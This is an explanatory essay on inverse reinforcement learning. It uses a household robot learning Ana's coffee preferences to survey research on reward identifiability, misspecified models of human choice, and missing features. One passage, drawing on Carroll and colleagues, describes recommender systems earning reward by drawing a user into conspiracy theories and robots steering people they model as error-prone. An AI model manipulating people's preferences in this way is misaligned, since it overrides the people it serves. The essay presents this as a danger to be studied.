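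Two papers from 2026 develop the idea of choosing what to observe. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first watch an expert in each available environment, then pick whichever environment should reduce their uncertainty most. This substantially cut the number of demonstrations their method needed, and their guarantee covers use of the reward in any environment, including ones they did not observe. The robot may not need the full reward, since Rawat and Rust report a proof from 2022 that sufficiently different environments can guarantee transfer without it.

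A robot is also part of Ana's environment. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds, such as a ranger on patrol and a poacher. They prove that if the leader never varies its strategy, it may fail to learn what it needs about the follower's reward, even from infinitely many responses. If it varies its strategy to learn more, the loss from acting on the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of interactions, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions. No method can improve on that rate. A robot that brings Ana the same coffee at seven every day has a similar problem, even though she isn't its opponent, because it only sees how she responds to that one routine.

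### Settling the matter by assumption

Without new circumstances, the designer can add an assumption that favours one of the reward functions. Economists usually fix the reward for one action in every situation and work out the other rewards from it. In Rust's study of bus engines, as Kang describes it, the researcher fixes the reward for replacing the engine by supplying the replacement cost. In Ana's kitchen, the designer could assume that leaving ground coffee unused is worth 0, which would rule out every row of the table except the top one.

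Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. It is harmless for predicting behaviour in the same kitchen. But if Ana enjoys grinding and dislikes waste, as in the third row, the robot will wrongly conclude that she hates the noise, and it will switch to packets.

Another common assumption is that the reward is simple. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the reward that changes least often over time. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, fitting a single reward to as long a stretch of behaviour as possible before starting a new stretch. They also search for rewards built from as few features as possible, without requiring a designer to name them. Both methods recovered useful rewards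 in simulated grid worlds.

It seems reasonable to assume that Ana's values don't change from minute to minute, but simplicity is less helpful for deciding what those values are. A robot that picked the row with the fewest non-zero rewards couldn't choose between three of the four rows, because "dislikes grinding", "doesn't mind grinding" and "loves grinding" each have two. The packet is worth 3, 2 and 0 in those rows, respectively.

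Some machine learning methods assume that the reward depends only on the situation, not on the action. Kang shows that this can work, but only under further conditions, such as actions with predictable results. It also wouldn't suit this example, because Ana grinds beans and opens packets in the same situation. The assumption would give both actions the same reward, but the aim is to learn whether she prefers one.

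### One person in one kitchen

Ana has one grinder, one cupboard and one routine, so thirty ordinary mornings give the robot thirty observations of a single environment. More mornings would make its estimate of her behaviour more precise but would not help it distinguish between the rows of the table. This is most damaging to the view that a robot should infer values from choices, because that view relies entirely on ordinary choices.

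The robot can make a sensible first guess from what people have in common, but in this case watching Ana's mornings can't correct it. In the milk example, her reactions outweighed the population prior after about a week. Here, suppose nine people in ten dislike grinding and one in ten enjoys it. Both explanations predict every ordinary morning equally well, so the robot starts with odds of nine to one that Ana dislikes grinding and will have the same odds after ten years of watching her, even if she enjoys it.

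Teaching helps if Ana uses it to show the robot something new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let her give up some reward to convey more information, but Amin and colleagues point out that their game still takes place in a single environment, so the ambiguity remains. Tracking the particular mug has the same weakness, because her attachment to it shows only when there is a duplicate on the shelf. Asking her questions is least affected, because a question can be about a step that never occurs on its own or a packet that isn't in the cupboard yet.

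Rare events will provide some variety, such as the grinder wearing out, Ana oversleeping, or a guest bringing the wrong kind of coffee. But these mornings help only if she values the same things on them as she usually does. On holiday she may enjoy grinding because she isn't in a hurry, and a robot that learned from holidays and workdays together would get both wrong. It could treat "in a hurry" as part of the situation, but then it would have more rewards to learn.

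The robot can decide which coffee to buy without knowing her whole reward function. It can put a packet next to the beans and see which she takes over a few mornings. To find out whether she minds the grinding itself, and so whether to buy a quieter grinder, it needs to see how long she persists with a grinder that keeps failing, or ask her whether the noise bothers her.

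## What goes wrong when the model of the person is wrong

Nearly every method so far has assumed that the robot knows how Ana turns her values into choices, and that she either always picks the best option or makes mistakes at a known rate. Real people also forget things, misjudge them, give in to temptation and change. Suppose Ana makes a fifth cup of coffee at four o'clock on about three afternoons in five, and sleeps badly afterwards. A robot that takes her choices at face value will conclude that she wants the cup, and may start bringing it to her. Whether bringing it helps her depends on why she makes it.

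| Why Ana makes a fifth cup | What would help |
|---|---|
| She enjoys it more than she minds the bad night | Make it for her |
| She thinks the afternoon beans are decaffeinated | Tell her they aren't |
| She means to skip it and gives in | Keep the coffee out of sight |
| She refills the pot without thinking | Ask whether she wants it |
| She is so used to caffeine that four cups no longer wake her | Find out whether she would rather cut down |

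A recording of her afternoons could look the same in all five cases. If the robot's learning method assumes the wrong case, the error is called *misspecification*, a false assumption about how the person chooses.

### Behaviour as the product of a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle which explanation is right. They treat a person's policy π as the product of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy:

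p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases, habits and lapses. The robot observes only π and has to work out both p and R, which is like having to name two numbers given only their product, 12. The table shows three pairs of p and R that fit Ana's choice of coffee.

| Planner | Worth of coffee | Worth of tea | Worth of water | What Ana makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best option | 3 | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
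| Anti-rational: picks the worst option | −3 | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed routine, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | Coffee |

A robot that believed the top row would make her coffee, one that believed the middle row would make her something other than coffee, and one that believed the bottom row would have no reason to make her a drink. The indifferent planner fits her behaviour with any reward function, so the robot can't rule out any of them without an assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

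Watching Ana in new environments doesn't help, although it did when the robot knew that she chose well. If the coffee runs out, the rational planner picks tea because 1 is more than 0, and the anti-rational planner picks tea because −1 is less than 0. The indifferent planner picks tea if the routine includes "tea when there is no coffee". The proof already covers new environments, because it assumes that the robot knows what Ana would do in every situation.

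Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that choosing the simplest pair fails too.

1. Any pair that fits Ana can be used to calculate her behaviour, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
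2. The indifferent pair consists of that shortest description plus a line such as "ignore the reward and do this". It is therefore about as short as any pair can be.
3. The right pair has to include more, such as how strongly each bias affects her and in which situations.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs, so the exact opposite of the right answer is about as simple as the right answer.

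Every step except the third is a proof that holds for any reasonable programming language. The third is an argument that draws on biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a correct planner would have to include that difference. But even if the third step were wrong and the right pair were the shortest, its rivals would be only slightly longer, so simplicity would favour it only slightly.

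Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, credit the same conclusion to *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a 2015 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano calls the problem "easy" because the learner has unlimited data. A robot with that much data could predict every one of Ana's fifth cups. But it couldn't tell from the prediction whether the cup was a mistake, and it needs to know that to help her do better than she does alone.

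Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student misjudged the time. A robot that attributed the delay to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

People often agree in these judgements, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. These assumptions, which the two call *normative assumptions*, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A simple example is that people rarely aim for the worst available result, which rules out the middle row of the table.

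Even if a robot could look inside a person's head, it would still need assumptions about how her choices relate to what she wants. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player with a very strong hand calls a bet. She may want money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has an even better hand. Her brain would do a different calculation in each case, but an observer would have to know which part of the calculation represents the cards and which represents the opponent to tell the two apart.

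### Building in particular mistakes

The theorem leaves open how much a robot has to assume. One approach is to write specific human errors into the planner. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for false beliefs and temptation. They kept the Boltzmann choice rule but gave less weight to later rewards, multiplying a reward d steps away by

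1 / (1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. This is *hyperbolic discounting*, and it can make a person's plans inconsistent. For example, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

It can also explain the fifth cup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cup benefits Ana by 4 at four o'clock and harms her by 7 at midnight, that k is 1, and that a step is eight hours.

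| When Ana considers the cup | The cup | The bad night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At eight in the morning | 4/2 = 2 | −7/3 = −2.33 | −0.33 |
| At four in the afternoon | 4 | −7/2 = −3.5 | +0.5 |
| With no discounting | 4 | −7 | −3 |

At eight Ana plans to skip the cup, and at four she wants it. With α = 1, she makes it on 62% of afternoons. A robot that uses the plain Boltzmann rule can fit that figure exactly by concluding that the cup is worth 0.5 to her. A robot that models temptation could conclude that it is worth −3 to her. Evans and colleagues count the undiscounted total as what the person really prefers, which is a normative assumption. Someone else might count what Ana wants at four as her real preference.

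The model distinguishes *naive* people, who expect to keep to their plans, from *sophisticated* ones, who foresee that they won't. If Ana is sophisticated, she may ask the robot at breakfast to lock the coffee away before four. Her request would be strong evidence of temptation, because someone who simply wanted a fifth cup would have no reason to ask.

Evans and colleagues tested their model on a simulated person who, in three episodes, ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, after a detour that avoided the doughnut shop. A model without temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. Their model, which allows for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 27 of 50 human judges (54%) also thought so. Both figures are close to 50%, so the experiment supports only the modest conclusion that counting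 choices can make a robot too confident.

In another of their experiments, 71 people explained similar walks without knowing what the walker knew. They suggested false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For instance, the walker might not have known that a nearer shop was open. The robot can also easily test for a false belief at home by telling Ana that the afternoon beans contain caffeine and seeing whether she still makes the cup.

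### When mistakes are informative

If the robot knows which mistakes Ana makes, it can learn more from them than from perfect choices. Suppose it is trying to learn whether the fifth cup gives her 2 or 4. If she gave the bad night its full weight of 7, she would refuse the cup in both cases, and the robot would learn nothing. If she discounts the night to 3.5, she tends to refuse the cup when it gives her 2 and accept it when it gives her 4.

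*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports the same effect in a driving simulation. With four possible reward functions, the learner started with two bits of uncertainty. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the learner gained less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road if speed mattered enough to them, so the learner gained 1.0 bits. In small random worlds, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested were more informative than perfect rationality at some strength, as long as the learner knew the kind and the strength.

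When Chan and colleagues' learner assumed that a systematically biased person slips at random (the Boltzmann rule), it could end up further from the truth than if it had kept its prior. In the same way, a robot that has watched Ana for a month with the wrong model may serve her worse than one that only knows what most people like. But the learner usually did much better than with the Boltzmann rule when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was better than assuming none.

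All of these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that experimenters can't look up a real person's reward function to check the answer, and if they infer it from what the person does or says, they rely on assumptions that could be wrong.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they first trained the network on tasks with known rewards, so that it could learn how the person planned. In another, they knew none of the rewards, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the estimated rewards together.

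The tests of these methods used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, including impatient, overconfident and underconfident ones, in grid worlds of 196 squares. The score is the share of the possible reward that a robot would collect by acting on what it had learned.

| What the learner assumes about the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 67.0% |
| Follows the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
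| Nothing specific, but some rewards are known | 89.5% |
| Close to optimal, with details to be learned | 86.4% |
| Nothing, with planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% |

The bottom row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. That version was better at predicting behaviour. When the demonstrator was optimal, it predicted 72% of actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started close to optimal. It had found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour well, but the reward function was almost useless by itself. So a robot can predict what Ana will do next without having learned what she wants.

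The learned planners also had a practical weakness because a neural network plans only approximately. Shah and colleagues compared them with an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour. For demonstrators who were biased but never slipped at random, the exact planner scored between 87.5% and 98.9%, beating the network trained on known rewards in every case. For some demonstrators who did slip at random, its score fell to about 9%. In these worlds, ignoring random slips could do far more damage than ignoring a bias. This may be partly because a biased demonstrator who still reaches the best square reveals where it is.

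Ana's robot couldn't use this method directly, because each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations and the robot has only thirty mornings to learn from. She may also plan differently when she is half asleep at seven than when she is tired at four. A manufacturer could learn common biases from many households and give them to the robot as a starting point, but the manufacturer would need some tasks in which it knew what people wanted.

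### What a small modelling error costs

No model of Ana will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. Two groups of researchers have given different answers.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, start with the bad case. When actions can vary continuously, they can always construct a person whose behaviour is almost exactly what the model expects and whose reward the learner nonetheless gets badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely to occur by accident. For more natural errors, they prove that

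average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average difference in behaviour

where the difference in behaviour compares the person's real choice probabilities with those the model predicts, and c measures how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the weights. If the model improves, the limit on the error shrinks in proportion. The proof requires, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less likely to choose it. Many natural biases satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

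Hong and colleagues also tested real people. Ten players tried to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. As its model moved from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of the ten players, its estimate steadily improved, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake. This is encouraging, but the learner had to find only one number. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would single out one reward function if the model were right, which isn't true of the data from Ana's ordinary mornings.

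Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, drop that assumption and are much more pessimistic. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate, or about how likely an action is to lead to each result, the reward function it learns can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. Economists' estimates of how heavily people discount the future vary widely, so a robot will certainly have Ana's rate slightly wrong.

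They also object to Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance to measure error. If all the weights are tiny, a reward function and its exact opposite are very close by this measure, although the two reward opposite behaviour.

The grinder example shows how a tiny error can matter, and why it usually won't. In potential shaping, the advance and the later deduction cancel only at the right discount rate. If the robot's rate is off by 0.01, an advance of 1,000 leaves a remainder of 10, which outweighs a drink worth 3. But the person in that example would have to love grinding and hate coffee to an implausible degree. The advances in the earlier table were at most 3, so the same error would leave at most 0.03. Skalse and Abate's result covers the worst case over all reward functions, and they say that restricting the possible functions might avoid it. A prior that makes extreme rewards unlikely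 is one such restriction, provided that it doesn't exclude what Ana values.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a learner with the wrong α in the Boltzmann rule still ranks all policies correctly, because the error only rescales the rewards. In the taste-and-caffeine example, however, the odds depended heavily on α because the robot was choosing between two hypotheses with fixed reward sizes, so it couldn't rescale them to make up for the error.

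### Learning without a good demonstrator

A recent alternative replaces the detailed model of how a person errs with a limit on how badly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward function R for which

value of the best policy − value of what the demonstrator did ≤ ε

where ε is the most that the demonstrator's mistakes could cost. They do this for each demonstrator and keep only the reward functions that pass every test. If the robot allows that Ana's afternoon choices may cost her up to 4, seeing her drink the fifth cup tells it only that the cup is worth at least −4. That is a cautious conclusion, and the true value of −3 survives.

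Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with 20 portals that moved a traveller from one square to another. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The table shows the average error of the learned reward function, measured by how far the truly best behaviour falls short of optimal under that function.

| Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
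| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Limits on each demonstrator's mistakes | 0.389 | 0.043 |

Maximum entropy IRL barely improved because it counted whatever the demonstrators did often as valuable, including their mistakes. The newer method combined what each of them did well. The demonstrators all had the same reward function, so Ana's robot couldn't simply add recordings of her housemate, whose values may differ from hers. It could perhaps treat Ana in a hurry, Ana half asleep and Ana on a Sunday as three imperfect demonstrators, but nobody has tested this, and her values may also differ between those situations.

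The method still needs a normative assumption, which is the size of ε. If the robot allows a loss of only 1, it will conclude that the fifth cup is worth at least −1 and rule out the true value. If it sets no limit, it can't rule out any value. When the limits are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the result performs. In a home, that check would need some other evidence of what Ana wants.

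### When the person changes

All these methods also falsely assume that the reward function is fixed. In the milk example, after 100 unhappy reactions the robot's estimate of Ana's weight on milk was −0.88. If she then came to like milk, with reactions averaging +1, the robot would need 93 more mornings before its estimate rose above zero. If it used only her latest 20 reactions, it would need seven, but its estimates would always be noisier. A designer has to decide how quickly the robot should discard old reactions.

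The problem is harder when the robot causes the change. Many people dislike coffee at first and come to enjoy it by drinking it. Suppose Ana's housemate is one of them. Each of his first ten cups would be worth −1 to him, and each later cup +1. Going without is worth 0. The robot is deciding whether to serve him coffee for the next thirty mornings.

| Whose judgement counts | Total worth of thirty cups | What the robot does |
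|---|---|---|
| His, at the moment of each cup | −10 + 20 = +10 | Serves coffee |
| His, as he is today | −30 | Never serves coffee |
| His, as he would be at the end | +30 | Serves coffee |

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cases where the machine's actions can change a person's *cognitive state*, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so there may be no policy that is best under all of them.

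The paper calls the top row of the table *real-time reward*, and argues that recommendation systems trained on clicks effectively use it. In its example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who rates this at −100 at first and at +100 once he believes them. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, it gets more reward by converting him. The middle row, *initial reward*, scores everything by the preferences the person started with. This protects Bob if he starts out sceptical, but if he is already a believer, the system will keep him one. Under the same rule, a robot that learned Ana's tastes while she was drinking five cups a day would keep serving five after she had decided to cut down.

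More detailed mathematics doesn't settle which judgement should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same table of numbers could describe drawing Bob into conspiracy theories and helping a willing housemate acquire a taste for coffee, which most people would welcome. They compared eight ways of defining what the machine should aim for. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or was so cautious that in many situations the machine could do nothing. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people help friends whose wishes change even though they haven't solved the problem in theory.

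A robot that accepts corrections, as Liang and colleagues' agent does, can keep up with changed preferences. But if the robot has led the housemate to like coffee, he has nothing to correct. Regular caffeine drinkers, for example, can get headaches when they stop, so if the robot brings Ana coffee every day, it may help cause the headaches that make the next cup so welcome.

Modelling Ana's mistakes also gives the robot a reason to interfere. If it believes that she often fails to get what she wants, it can score higher by steering her. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this danger and propose that a machine has overridden someone's preferences when it has put them in a situation where their own behaviour serves their reward function badly. But they concede that by this definition, even failing to make an imperfect person fully rational counts as overriding them. As with throwing away the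 chipped mug, it may be safer to forbid certain actions than to rely on the robot's estimate of what Ana would want.

### What the robot can assume about Ana

The best-supported assumption is that Ana's behaviour mostly serves what she values. Behaviour alone can't prove this, but people assume it whenever they interpret one another, and without it Shah and colleagues' learner recovered almost nothing. The robot should also assume that she sometimes slips at random, because learners that expected perfect choices did very badly when there were slips. The exact form of the Boltzmann rule has much weaker support. The robot can partly check it by seeing how consistently she chooses when offered the same options again.

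The robot needs separate evidence before it attributes a particular bias to her, because assuming the wrong bias can be worse than learning nothing. Evidence of temptation would be a plan that she makes and repeatedly breaks, or a request to lock the coffee away. Until it has such evidence, the robot should consider several explanations for the fifth cup, including that she simply likes it. It can reasonably treat her tastes as stable for a few weeks, but not for years. If it caused her to like something, it shouldn't count that liking as proof that it was right to do so.

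To justify more detailed models, researchers would need to observe real people whose goals they know from another source. Hong and colleagues knew people's goals in Lunar Lander because everyone was trying to reach the pad. In a household version, researchers could pay people to prepare specified drinks every morning for a month and record the mistakes they make when they are tired or in a hurry. That would reveal slips and false beliefs, but not temptation, since the drinks wouldn't be for them. To study temptation, researchers could ask people in the morning what they plan to drink, record what they drink in the afternoon, and ask the next day whether they are glad they did.

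Ana's robot could keep the same three records for her. If, week after week, she says at eight that she doesn't want a fifth cup, makes one at four, and regrets it the next morning, the robot can tell her what it has noticed and ask which of her answers it should follow.

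## Whether the robot can represent what the person cares about

When Ana tells the robot why she makes a fifth cup, the robot can use her answer only if it measures what the answer is about. The robot's reward function gives a weight to each feature on a list, so a feature that isn't on the list can't get one.

Suppose Ana drinks hot coffee at seven because the kitchen is cold before the heating comes on. The robot records the time and what she drinks, but it has no thermometer. In January the kitchen is cold every morning and warm by noon, when she has iced coffee. The robot concludes that she values hot coffee at seven and iced coffee at noon. In July it will hand her hot coffee in a warm kitchen, and if the heating fails one winter day, it will bring her iced coffee at noon.

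The error takes another form in a month with mixed weather. If hot coffee is worth 3 more to Ana than iced coffee when the kitchen is cold and 3 less when it is warm, then with α = 1 she takes the hot coffee on 95% of cold mornings and 5% of warm ones. If 20 of April's 30 mornings are cold, she takes it on about 65% of the month's mornings. A robot that knows only the time can match that figure by concluding that hot coffee at seven is worth just 0.62 more to her than iced. It mistakes someone with strong and consistent preferences for someone who hardly cares which coffee she gets. More mornings with the same mix of weather would make the robot more certain of the 0.62.

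A missing feature can distort the other weights as well. If Ana drinks hot coffee from a mug and iced coffee from a glass, a robot that doesn't represent temperature may decide that she is in the mood for a mug on some mornings. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. None of the robot's candidate reward functions is right in this case, whereas in the problem with the grinder the true one was among the candidates and a change of circumstances could single it out. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that tracking uncertainty doesn't help here, because the robot considers which of its hypotheses is correct and not whether any of them is.

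### Noticing that a feature is missing

That paper proposes that the robot estimate how well its features can explain what a person does. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) added a way to learn the missing feature. In its example, a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm away. The robot has features for the height of the table and the angle of the cup but none for laptops.

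1. It applies the Boltzmann choice rule to the push, but treats the reliability number (β here, α in earlier sections) as its confidence in its own features. If some weighting of the features makes the push look sensible, β is high and the robot just updates the weights.
2. If β falls below a threshold, it asks the person for *feature traces*. For each one, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak.
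3. It trains a small neural network to give each position a number between 0 and 1 that falls along every trace.
4. It adds this number to its list of features with a weight of zero, returns to the original push and updates the weight.

A trace contains a lot of information because any two points on it form a comparison. The traces had 39 points on average. A trace of that length gives 741 comparisons, so ten of them give more than 7,000.

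An alternative is to skip the list of features and train a large network to learn the reward directly from the positions of everything in the scene. Bobu and colleagues compared the two approaches in three tasks on a real robot arm. Their method came closer to the true reward with every amount of data they tried, even though the alternative received more data points. Many different functions of 27 position measurements can fit ten demonstrations, and most of them fail in other situations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* extends the idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately, then shows the robot how to combine them.

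Twelve people also taught three features to a simulated arm, with ten traces for each. The features they taught were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than those the researchers taught. But all twelve had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues add that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Later methods may need less help. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a method that didn't depend on a list of features outperformed Bobu and colleagues' method when one or more features were missing, though the teacher was simulated.

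If Ana's robot had a thermometer, the method would work in April but not in January. In April the time predicts her choices poorly, so β would be low and the robot would ask for help. In January the time predicts her choices as well as the temperature would, so the robot would not detect that anything was missing. Without a thermometer, it couldn't learn the feature in either month, because a network can only calculate a feature from what the robot's sensors record.

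### Using language to choose the features

A language model can suggest features before the robot has made any mistakes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) cites a 2024 method by Peng and colleagues in which a language model rates how relevant each feature is to a described task, and it uses a similar filter. Merker and colleagues described an arm carrying a fragile coffee cup across a cluttered table and asked GPT-5.2 about eight features, one at a time. The model had to answer 1 only if a typical human would expect that ignoring the feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and 0 if this was unclear. The filter removed irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple or a fork, so the robot didn't waste the person's time on them.

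The words "typical human" make this a test of general worth. Most people lose nothing by drinking from another mug, so the filter would probably remove "uses the blue mug" from the list for Ana's kitchen. This is worse than starting with a population prior that gives the mug a low weight, because the robot can raise a low weight when it sees new evidence but can't learn any weight for a feature that isn't on the list.

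Using the language model to add features would be safer. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) mentions recent work in which language models write new features as code. Ana's robot could ask a model why someone might want a hot drink on some mornings and not others. The model would probably list a cold kitchen among the reasons, and the robot's manufacturer could then add a thermometer.

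### Features that matter only in some situations

A robot with a thermometer could still misjudge what Ana wants if it gave every feature a fixed weight. She wants a hot drink in a cold kitchen but not in a warm one, so a single weight for "hot drink" would average the two preferences. The robot could learn a separate reward function for each situation, but it would have to start learning again whenever the situation changed.

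Forsey-Smerek and colleagues keep the weights fixed and let the features depend on the situation. Their reward function is

R(s) = w₁φ′₁(s) + w₂φ′₂(s) + … + wₖφ′ₖ(s)

where each φ′ is a *calibrated feature*, a measurement that the robot has adjusted for everything else it knows about the situation. For example, a robot arm's distance from the stove matters a lot when the stove is hot. When it is off, the calibrated feature should be the same at every distance. The weight w expresses how much the person cares about safety compared with, say, speed, and this doesn't change when someone turns on the stove.

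To learn the adjustment, the robot shows the person two scenes and asks in which one it better respects one feature, such as distance from the person. The person can also say the scenes are equal. Because the question is about one feature, the person doesn't have to weigh it against the others.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The robot first learned the calibrated features from 100 answers per feature. It then learned a new reward function from ordinary questions about which scene the person preferred. When one feature depended on the situation, the robot predicted between 75% and 86% of the person's other choices after five of these questions. The best rival method, which learned a shared representation from many tasks, predicted between 65% and 74%. When all three features depended on the situation, the robot predicted 79–81% and the rival method 71–75%.

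Twelve people aged 22 to 65 then taught a simulated robot how far to stay from a person when carrying utensils of different sharpness, and how far to stay from a stove at different heats. They gave 100 answers for each feature, which was expected to take eight to ten minutes. Afterward, they judged four versions of the result without knowing which was which.

| Answers used | How well it matched their preference (4 to 28) | Average rank (1 is best, 4 worst) |
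|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 50 answers. The participants had described their preferences in writing beforehand. For utensils, six of the twelve gave the same general rule, that sharper utensils should be further away. Two more gave this rule but added that spoons and spatulas are equally sharp. The other four each had their own rule. One wanted a personal zone that not even a spoon could enter, and another didn't mind where the spoon and spatula went. For the stove, seven shared a general rule and five had their own. One of the five wanted the robot to keep its distance from a hot stove unless it was holding a spatula.

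A robot could therefore start with "keep sharp things away from people" and be roughly right for nearly everyone. The study may understate how much people differ, because a single reviewer sorted the answers and put everyone who gave no details into the general group. Two people who both wrote "the sharper, the further" might still disagree about how far away to keep a fork.

The method also needs someone to supply the basic features and, in these experiments, to know which of them depend on the situation. It could learn that the temperature of Ana's drink matters more in a cold kitchen, but only if someone had already listed temperature as a feature.

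### Not caring and not paying attention

A robot can have the right feature and still give it too little weight because the person neglected it while demonstrating. Someone carrying a cup across a table may concentrate on keeping it upright and pass a laptop at all sorts of distances, even though the laptop matters to them. Merker and colleagues describe this by giving each feature its own reliability number:

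P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

Here φ is the total amount of a feature along the path, w is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how carefully they attended to it. β and w affect what the person does only through their product. If that product is close to zero, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about laptops or wasn't thinking about them.

Merker and colleagues look for features that a demonstrator neglected by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations, since one that someone controls carefully should vary little. For comparison, they simulate demonstrators who attend to different sets of features and record the usual variation for each. The robot picks the set of neglected features that best fits the demonstrations it saw. It then names them, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop",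 and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns the weights, it relies on the new demonstrations for the features it named and on the old ones for the rest.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five extra ones, this usually recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. The advantage was small when the neglected feature was height above the table, because the initial demonstrations happened to handle height well.

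Twelve people then guided a real robot arm. They knew that it should keep the mug upright and close to the table and stay away from electronics and people. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions. The first row of the table shows how much the conditions changed the quality of the learned reward, on a normalised scale.

| | Robot gives no guidance | Robot shows its current attempt | Robot names the feature |
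|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only condition that improved the reward, but the gain was small and depended on how the program used the demonstrations. When the program treated old and new demonstrations alike, the reward got worse even after the robot had named the feature (−0.017). When it gave the new demonstrations special treatment in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Naming the feature may therefore help mainly because the robot can then interpret the demonstration in light of what the person was attending to. Naming did change what people did, though. Nearly everyone concentrated on a feature that the robot named, but after watching the robot's attempt, people often misidentified the neglected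 feature.

The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the study didn't test whether variation reveals what real people neglect. In a home, low variation can also have causes other than careful attention. Ana uses the blue mug in all thirty recordings, but she may just take whichever mug is at the front of the cupboard.

### Finding the user's own cup

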